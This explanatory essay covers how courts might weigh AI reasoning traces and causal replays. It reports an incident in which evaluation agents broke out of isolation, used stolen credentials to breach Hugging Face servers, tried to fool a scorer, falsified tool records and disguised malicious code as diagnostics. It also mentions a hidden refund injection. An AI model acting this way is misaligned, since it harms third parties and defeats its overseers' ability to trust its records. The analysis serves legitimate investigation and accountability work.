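Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the maternity gap contributed to the refusal. The table shows how much the trace should change her estimate, using invented rates for three models.

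| How the model writes about gaps | Mentions the gap when it mattered | Mentions the gap when it did not | Judge's belief after silence | Judge's belief after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 20% | 3% | 26% | 74% |
| Whenever they matter | 93% | 3% | 3% | 93% |
| In most cases, regardless | 65% | 60% | 27% | 32% |

The rule of thumb describes the first model, for which a mention changes the judge's mind a great deal and silence barely changes it. For the second model, silence is strong evidence for the lender. For the third, both are weak evidence. So a lender could rely on silence if it could show that its agent behaves like the second model, as the models in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's coding task roughly did. But the results on loans, everyday choices and medical diagnoses are closer to the first model.

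Researchers have studied omissions much more than false admissions, so the stronger half of the rule has less support than it seems to have. Bürger and colleagues note that their method cannot identify when a factor had no influence, and that a model could get a perfect score by listing every factor as influential. Arcuschin and colleagues found a model that partly does this. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Of 30 hidden biases detected in the other six models, 17 had no statistically significant effect on Grok. If a lawyer found a remark about race in one of Grok's traces, it might therefore reflect only a habit of mentioning race.

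Courts trust damaging statements from people partly because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. This reason does not extend to a model, which has no money or liberty to lose. A model also learned to write from text in which people discuss bad reasons as well as act on them, so it may mention a bad reason without having acted on it. Interpretability researchers have found internal mechanisms that contradict a model's description of its method, and developers can train a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

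Where a remark appears in the reasoning may also matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) mentions an experiment in which corrupting a reasoning step no longer affected the answer once the trace was about 70 to 85 per cent complete. If that holds for the lender's agent, a comment in the closing lines about the gap may have come too late to influence the refusal.

The lawyer can test an admission by asking for traces for approved applicants who also had gaps. If the agent calls the gap a warning sign as often in approvals as in refusals, the remark in her client's trace proves little. If the remark appears mostly in refusals, the lender will have more trouble dismissing it as boilerplate, although the refused applicants might have had longer gaps.

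In many traces, the model will mention the gap and then dismiss it. Grok's reasoning about loans described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiments, some traces dismissed a detail that had changed the model's ratings. The lender would still present such a sentence as a denial, but it proves that the information reached the model and that the model connected it with the decision. That gives the lawyer a good reason to ask for paired tests, which a trace that never mentioned the gap would not.

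Even low error rates would not show what happened to one applicant. Bürger and colleagues make claims only about large sets of traces, because their experiment cannot show which of the correct diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate what share of an illness is due to a chemical, and some American courts have required that share to exceed half before inferring that the chemical probably harmed a particular claimant. The 19 per cent for the patient's sex is well below half. But it is a minimum, so a defendant could not use it to show that the patient's sex probably made no difference.

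An admission is most convincing when other records confirm it. If an agent's trace contains a plan to copy a password file, and its tool calls then carry out that plan step by step, a court has little need to ask whether the trace was faithful in general. When an agent refuses a loan, the refusal is the only action to compare with the trace, and the agent could have refused for many reasons.

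## What investigators learned from reading raw reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, let investigators compare agents' reasoning with their actions on a large scale. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off. It meant the agents to work without contact with one another or the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible. Some agents left messages for one another in an internal software store, found a way onto the internet, and collected Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly visible online. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging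 Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

OpenAI then let three outsiders read the agents' raw reasoning, which it doesn't show to customers. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

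### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

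The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the material with AI. They couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

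OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the traces, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. With a court-appointed expert, the judge would settle the questions, and a protective order could keep OpenAI's secrets confidential without giving the company a say in the wording.

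### Why the agents broke in

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also said the goal was to steal test solutions, and cited Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions. The agents downloaded private files from a similar benchmark, which fits this explanation.

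The traces suggest that the agents were instead trying to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had much less need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

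An investigator with only the attack logs would have struggled to work this out, because the agents were trying to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. Investigators can infer a sensible motive from conduct, but a motive based on a mistake is hard to infer without some record of the mistake.

The numbers behind the finding are less decisive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, about 60 were assigned to the scorer and about 30 to solutions or records. If 15 of the agents assigned to the scorer belonged in the other group, the two groups would be about equal, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. They also consider the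 two categories ambiguous, since an agent might want the record of another attempt either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer worked.

The message board supports their conclusion more firmly. For more than a day before the attack, most of the activity there was about ways to deceive the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by leaving behind automatic alerts that would report on the scorer after their runs ended. An agent trying only to get its own answer would have had no reason to do this.

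OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluations. Its public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be true if "solving" a task means getting a passing score. But a court might distinguish copying an answer from studying the examiner to fake a legitimate solution, because the second involves a plan to deceive.

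### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that it was going outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test. These findings make it hard to believe the suggestion in Fortune's July article that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

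A few agents acted on their doubts. One decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent appears to have dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

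Some of these findings depend on the traces much more than others do:

| Finding | Evidence in the traces | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinated the attack | Plans to join and divide the work | Messages, shared credentials and Hugging Face's own investigation |
| They chiefly wanted to learn about the scorer | Reasons given for joining | Messages assigning work on the scorer, and risky experiments to observe it |
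| They knew the attack was out of bounds | Repeated statements to that effect | Instructions to use only the specified flaw, and the vetoed email |
| They wanted to help one another | Statements about helping "peers" | Agents that gave up their own runs to test ideas for the group |
| They rarely tried to deceive people | Very little reasoning about it | Harmless-looking labels on malicious code, which suggest the opposite |

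The finding about deceiving people is the weakest because it depends mainly on what the agents didn't write. They often wrote about evading automated security checks but very rarely about hiding from humans. Yet one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as temporary diagnostics. A jury could see this as an attempt to mislead whoever reviewed the code, even without reading the agent's reasoning.

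Investigators have reasons to give these traces more weight than a loan agent's. The agents were working out long plans, and written reasoning tends to be more informative about plans than about simple judgments. They also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and a search for attempts to manipulate it found none. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the content of traces. If a developer rewarded agents for innocent-looking traces, later investigators might learn much less from the traces.

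In a lawsuit over the attack, a claimant's lawyer would probably learn more about what people at OpenAI knew from the company's incident records than from the reasoning traces. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the store and took it offline, but it resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

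### Records within the agents' reach

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these gave an incomplete picture. Wijk and colleagues took 15 messages about the attack and could match only three to agents in those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With these, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the probable source of six more. They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified some of the records.

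A lawyer who receives a company's selection of transcripts could run the same check if she also had an independent list of events to compare it with. In this case, the message board served as that list.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for places where an agent had happened to learn the time, and used those to estimate when the other actions took place. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Because the known times tend to cluster, the test reveals little about how accurate the estimates are where known times are scarce. An expert could use the estimates to describe the general course of the attack, but not to prove which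 of two agents acted first when their actions were close together.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified tool records, in which the command or result shown was not the real one. The agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer they imagined, not human investigators. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

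Falsified tool records undermine the usual way lawyers check a reasoning trace, which is to trust the tool records over the reasoning. In one transcript, the tool record showed a harmless command with an unexpected result, but in the trace the agent commented excitedly that the deception had worked. A lawyer who had only the tool records might have dismissed the unexpected result as an error.

Courts ask about chain of custody, the history of who has held a piece of evidence, because somebody might have altered the evidence. That history normally begins when an investigator collects the evidence, but here the agents had access to some of the systems before then. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the cluster that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts of the later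 break-in. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased it.

An American court would probably still admit the transcripts. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. Gaps in custody usually affect how much weight the item deserves. OpenAI's system recorded the transcripts separately from the log files that agents could edit, so the agents' edits didn't change the transcripts. Hugging Face's investigation also helps confirm the story, because the credentials OpenAI recovered from the agents' files included two that Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the attack. A company could strengthen its records by copying each transcript, as the system writes it, to storage that no agent can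 reach. This would prevent later edits, but it wouldn't catch a tool record that was false from the start.

### An AI model as the reader

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many were millions of tokens long, and even if each had been only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could but say they had to defer to it to a substantial extent. Among other mistakes, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It flagged ten cases as showing an agent considering whether to alert a human, but only three to six were genuine. It also missed several falsified tool records when searching for them,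 including one by the agent that founded the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it described the malicious code labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

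This bias weakens some findings more than others. A reader inclined to excuse the agents is more likely to have overlooked attempts to deceive people, and is unlikely to have invented statements by the agents that they knew the attack was out of bounds. The investigators also quote some of those statements word for word. The evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had no interest in hiding from humans.

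American courts have some experience with software that helps lawyers review documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved predictive coding, in which a program learns from lawyers' choices which documents are likely to be relevant. Lawyers then read the documents the program selects. But GPT-5.6 Sol also interpreted what it read, and many of its interpretations reached the report without anyone closely reading the underlying transcript.

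Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine in court, as long as the other side can inspect the originals. A summary with thirty verbatim excerpts would not meet that condition unless OpenAI also produced the transcripts. The expert who presented the summary would also have to defend the model's labels. She could ask people to label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's labels, then report how often the two sets matched. She could also repeat the analysis with another developer's model, which would at least remove the objection that a participant in the attack had reviewed the evidence.

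### What a fuller investigation would need

The traces help explain why agents thought attacking Hugging Face would be useful, but not why the model was disposed to attack. OpenAI's account of that disposition begins in May, when agents in training received tasks they could not complete and started leaving notes for one another. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training took place while agents could still use the earlier message board and reach the internet. This explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues had no remit to test it, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

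On 28 July, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR had published its own proposals for investigating such incidents. As The Decoder summarises them, companies should log incidents systematically, and independent researchers should lead the investigations of the most serious ones or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
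- read complete transcripts or have access to the environments in which the agents worked;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how that part affected the model's behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues eventually had nearly complete transcripts and could interview staff, but they could not run the main model or search its training data. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, so a later investigation could in principle do both.

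The law gives investigators little guidance on how to analyze an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to do one.

A claimant may also have trouble obtaining a company's own investigation. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped its lawyers, so it could argue that some of the investigation is protected work product. That argument failed for Capital One in 2020, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report after a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Work-product protection would not cover the agents' original transcripts.

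Critics thought the METR and Redwood team was far too small and its scope too narrow. They called for the kind of access that air-accident investigators have. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can inspect wreckage, demand records and issue subpoenas. The aircraft's manufacturer usually provides expertise, but it doesn't choose the questions or edit the findings.

This arrangement also limits what people can use in court. Under US law, people suing for damages cannot use the Board's report on the accident, including its conclusion about the cause, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. A court can order the disclosure of unpublished parts of a cockpit voice recording only when a fair trial requires it, and only under a protective order. Similar rules for AI might persuade developers to show investigators far more raw reasoning. But a person harmed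 by an agent would have to prove the cause again in court, with her own experts and perhaps without the reasoning traces.

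## What it takes to replay a decision and find its cause

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had written, but they could not run the main model again with one thing changed. Programmers routinely do this with ordinary software, using a debugger to stop a program at a chosen line, inspect the values in memory, change one and resume the program. If the lender had used an ordinary program with a rule about employment gaps, an expert could have stopped it just before it applied the rule, set the gap to zero and seen whether the refusal became an approval.

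Even ordinary programs can be hard to rerun if they depend on the time of day or on messages from other computers. Record-and-replay debuggers save these inputs during the original run and supply them again later. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents by treating each model output as another input to save. To test the loan agent's third step, an expert could supply the saved text of the first two steps and let the model continue, without having it repeat them.

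### What the expert would need

An expert with a complete transcript can stop at a step and inspect it, but to change something and continue, the expert also needs the same version of the model. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make old models available again, but it still withdraws them from service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as that model's retirement date and cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 because of its popularity, with no similar commitment for later models. If the lender's agent ran on a retired model, the applicant would have to persuade the developer to put the weights back on a server, or persuade a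 court to order it.

The expert would also need the model's full input: the lender's instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and the hidden reasoning. A lender that had kept the encrypted reasoning blocks might be able to send them back and resume the run from a chosen step without anyone reading the reasoning. The developer would still have to offer that version of the model.

The record has to show where each piece of text came from, because the same words can have different effects depending on their source. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved wrong claims, word for word, between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. Changing the source label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

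Tool results need saving too, because the applicant's credit file may have changed since the refusal. But if the altered agent requests something the original agent didn't, the saved results won't include it, and the expert would need a simulated tool. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools, not real ones with side effects. That is a serious gap for agents that send letters or move money, because a replay must not make a second payment.

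The last two items are the random draws and the software that served the model, and these are the hardest to recover.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

Engineers can switch off the random choice of tokens by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

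Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

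A server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on batch size, so the model's scores for each token vary slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this variation can change which one scores higher, and all the later text then follows from a different word.

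Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model. It got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. But the kernels are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, and the best deterministic version took 42. Outputs are also guaranteed to match only on the same hardware and software versions, so an expert who moved the lender's model to newer chips might get a different output.

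Different wording does not necessarily mean a different decision. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5 per cent. The load would probably make no difference for most applicants, but one close to the cut-off might have received the loan if the server had been less busy.

The loss of speed used to be a good reason not to run models this way. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output could cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 per cent, which may be why companies mostly kept the technique for debugging and verification. That reason is weaker now. Xin and colleagues report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026),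 a technical report on a leading open-weight model family, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout DeepSeek's system, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them mainly to make training consistent and easier to debug, but they would be just as useful to a court's expert.

A customer of a hosted model can't install such kernels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce sent a hosted model the same requests twice with the same seed, the number that starts a sequence of random draws. They could compare only four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and they couldn't rule out that some system along the way had discarded the seed. Still, a lender in the same position couldn't promise a court an exact replay.

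### Checking a replay against the original

An expert can also produce a replay that looks exact but isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the model with a fixed set of rules so the model's own variation could not affect the result. They saved the task's state at 24 points and restored each one. The restored copies had the same hash as the saved state, and the replay used the original run's seed. Yet the replay differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

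The saved state did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each copy started from the first number, even if the original had already drawn forty. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position, all 24 replays matched.

Five copies restored from the same point agreed with one another every time, even when all five differed from the original run. An expert's testimony that five replays gave identical results would therefore prove very little. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a replay to report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which unaltered replays match the original run. Shah also proposes reporting how often a replayed agent takes the same action as before, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah's paper gives no figure.

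The departures never changed the final grade for the task, because the rules retried each tool until it worked. A court interested only in the outcome might reasonably ignore them. But an agent that reads an error message and changes its plan could reach a very different outcome, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test that.

Many legal questions can be answered without an exact replay. Suppose the expert runs the lender's agent 100 times on the original application and gets 90 refusals, then 100 times without the maternity gap and gets 20. By the calculation used for the thyroid diagnoses, at least (90 − 20) ÷ 90, or 78 per cent, of the refusals in the first set depended on the gap, which is well over half. She could show this without the original random draws, but she would need the same model, instructions and data, and evidence that her setup behaves like the lender's.

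### Which of four steps refused the loan

Repeated runs can show that a detail in the application mattered. Finding out which of the agent's own steps went wrong is harder. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates the difficulty with an abstract chain of four steps, which fits the loan agent well:

1. The agent formats the application in one of two layouts. The choice has no effect on the outcome.
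2. It retrieves a credit file. Two people share the applicant's name, one with a bad record and one with a clean one, and the agent is equally likely to pick either.
3. It writes a note in one of two wordings, which also has no effect.
4. It sends values to the scoring tool. Nine times in ten they match the credit file. One time in ten the agent reverses them, so that a bad file looks clean or a clean one looks bad.

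Count a bad file or bad values as 1 and clean ones as 0. The outcome is then

refusal score = ½ × credit file + ½ × values sent.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.5 or more. In the applicant's run, the agent picked the stranger's bad file and passed its values on correctly, so the applicant scored 1.

To measure a step's effect, the expert has the agent redo that step many times and compares the average score with the original 1. The result depends on how she treats the steps that follow. Mahale distinguishes three measures:

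- For the total effect with fresh randomness, all later steps make new random draws.
- For the total effect with the original randomness, later steps can respond to the change but reuse their original draws.
- For the direct effect, later steps do exactly what they did in the original run, whatever happens before them.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
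|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting the application | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving the credit file | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Writing the note | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Sending values to the scoring tool | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, the irrelevant formatting step gets the same score, −0.50, as the decisive step of choosing a credit file. Redoing the formatting makes the agent choose a credit file again. It picks the clean one half the time, so the average score falls to 0.5 even though the formatting didn't affect the decision. Mahale proves that, under this method, the two steps have equal effects on every possible run of this chain, so no number of extra reruns would tell them apart.

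When the replay keeps the original randomness, the agent picks the same file whichever layout it uses, so the formatting has zero effect. Redoing the retrieval still produces the clean file half the time. In those runs, the agent sends clean values and the score drops to 0, so the average is again 0.5.

The direct effect of the credit file is smaller because the agent keeps sending the bad values even after retrieving the clean file. The score in those runs is 0.5, and the average is 0.75. Half of the file's effect therefore passes through the scoring step.

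But the measure that keeps the original randomness fails on about one run in ten. Suppose the agent had picked the bad file and then reversed the values. The applicant would have scored 0.5, which is still a refusal. If the expert redoes the retrieval and the agent picks the clean file, it reverses those values as well, and the score is 0.5 again. The credit file then appears to have no more effect than the formatting. The measure that uses fresh randomness is also zero here. Only the direct effect, still −0.25, shows that the file mattered.

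A lender should not be able to cite a zero from one run as proof that a step was harmless. But the total effect is exactly zero only when the file and the values count equally. If the file counted for 60 per cent of the score, its total effect on such a run would be −0.10 and its direct effect −0.30, so the total effect would understate the file's role but not hide it. Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case and does not know how often anything similar happens in real systems.

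The direct effect also has a weakness, because calculating it requires the expert to imagine the agent sending bad values after reading a clean file, which the agent would do only one time in ten. The less likely the imagined sequence is, the less a court should rely on the exact figure.

All three measures also come out at zero if the agent always makes the same choice when it redoes a step, however decisive the step was. This limits their use in a discrimination claim. An agent that marks down every maternity gap would mark down the applicant's in every rerun, so the step would seem to have no effect. To expose the bias, the expert has to change the application itself, as in the paired tests.

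### Where the outcome became fixed

Shah's method gives an expert five ways to intervene at a step: redo it, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier history, or switch to another model. Shah's main example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The agent had already made its decision before it issued the refund, though someone reading the log might blame the later step.

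Shah uses fresh randomness in replays and recognises that this can make an early, irrelevant step seem important. Shah therefore chooses the last step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and calls it the point of commitment because redoing any later step would no longer keep the run from failing.

Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it picked the scoring step every time. In 52 of those runs, the credit file had the largest total effect with the original randomness. Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong. Shah's rule identifies where the refusal became inevitable, while Mahale's measure identifies the step whose own result made the difference. If one company supplied the credit file and another the scoring tool, each would have reason to prefer the measure that pointed to the other.

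The answer Shah's rule gives can also depend on how many reruns the expert makes. Redoing the scoring step changes the average by only 0.05. An expert who made few reruns might not detect such a small effect, and the rule would then point to the credit file instead. A court should ask for the number of reruns as well as the answer.

Neither approach handles joint causes well when the expert examines one step at a time. Suppose the agent refuses the applicant only because it retrieves the wrong file and fails to notice that the date of birth doesn't match. The applicant would have got the loan if either mistake had been corrected, so each seems to be the whole cause and the two shares add up to 200 per cent. Shah divides the causation using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds across every combination of the others, which would give each mistake half.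 In a test with two equally responsible steps and a third that did nothing, Shah's software assigned 0.44, 0.45 and roughly zero, and the total came within 0.001 of the correct 0.91. These are shares of causation, and a court might still blame one company more than the other.

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a simpler test. A language model writes several corrected versions of a step, and the software reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns failure into success. This is useful for repairing an agent but is a loose standard for assigning blame, because a correction late in a run might make up for someone else's earlier mistake.

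All these methods take more work than asking a language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step. But Shah reports that the best accuracy on a standard benchmark for that task is only about 14 per cent. Mahale notes that this figure is an average over four test settings, so accuracy in any one of them may be different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the more basic objection that a reader of the finished transcript cannot distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely came before it.

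### Twelve things to record

Mahale uses these measures to work out what a company would have to record, and divides it into four levels, each including the ones before it. The lowest level is what EU law on high-risk AI systems will require companies to document and log.

| Level | What an examiner could do | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| As filed today | Monitor the system as a whole | Technical documentation, and logs in whatever detail the company chooses |
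| Reconstructable | Put the steps behind one decision in order | 1. An ID and position for each step, and the step whose output it used<br>2. The type of each step, such as a model call or a retrieval<br>3. All inputs and outputs, or hashes of them with the content kept elsewhere<br>4. The rule that turned the result into a decision, with no model involved in it |
| Replayable | Change one step and rerun what follows | 5. A key that reproduces each random draw<br>6. The probabilities from which the model's tokens came<br>7. The versions of the model, software and hardware<br>8. Whether each tool can safely run again<br>9. The outside data that each tool read, and when |
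| Contestable | Defend or challenge the finding in a dispute | 10. Retention for as long as the technical documentation<br>11. One company responsible for the whole record, or a shared ID across companies<br>12. The direction of each effect, and how often a calculated share was meaningless |

The fifth item takes almost no work if engineers include it from the start, but nobody can add it after a decision. The key must depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repeat. If it depended on how many draws the software had already made, a change to the second step could alter the draws for the fourth. The expert would then unknowingly be measuring the effect with fresh randomness.

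Mahale considers the sixth item the most expensive and the one companies are most likely to resist. The list includes it because reusing a random draw does not always reproduce the same choice. The software in effect lays the possible tokens end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where the random draw lands. If an early token becomes slightly more probable, the later ones shift, and the same draw may land on a different token. In simulations where 18 per cent of the probability had moved between tokens, the same draw gave the same token as much as 63 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4 per cent with one of 100,000. A method that compares the old and new probabilities kept the same token 82 per cent of the time in every case. Mahale has not tried either method on a language model.

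The twelfth item covers steps that push the outcome in both directions. A retrieved document might support approval but also trigger an alarm in a later check. In one of Mahale's examples, a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through later steps, for a total of +0.30. Reporting that later steps carried 133 per cent of the effect would be arithmetically correct but useless to a judge.

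The fourth item suits the loan agent, whose refusals follow from a score and a cut-off. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because somebody has to judge whether each new answer is dangerous. If another model does the judging, its own inconsistency affects the result.

The lender could record the order and type of its agent's steps, its cut-off rule, and what each tool read, but not the random draws, the token probabilities or the details of the serving software, because these are on the developer's side. Unless the lender runs an open-weight model itself, it can get a replayable record only if the developer offers one, and it would have to negotiate for that before any dispute arose.

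The specification is an untested proposal from a preprint dated 9 September 2026, of which Mahale is the sole author. The preprint includes a detailed plan for an experiment on a real, regulated decision system but no results, because no such system was available. The experiment would test whether the signals monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, identify the steps that determined the outcome. No company has tried to meet the twelve requirements, and the cost estimates are based on reasoning, not measurement. The arithmetic of the four-step chain doesn't depend on any of this, so the warning about fresh randomness holds even if the specification proves impractical.

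### Flight recorders and structured reasoning records

Other proposals aim to make the record trustworthy. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" meant to capture what an agent sent over the network, not just what its programmers chose to log. It addresses a complaint that any expert in the applicant's case might share: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday."

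*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for disputes between organisations. Each entry links what the agent intended, which policy check it passed, whether a person approved, what it did and the outcome. The entries form a hash chain, in which each contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. A company that controlled the whole log could still recalculate the entire chain, so the system also places fingerprints on a public blockchain, where the company cannot quietly replace them.

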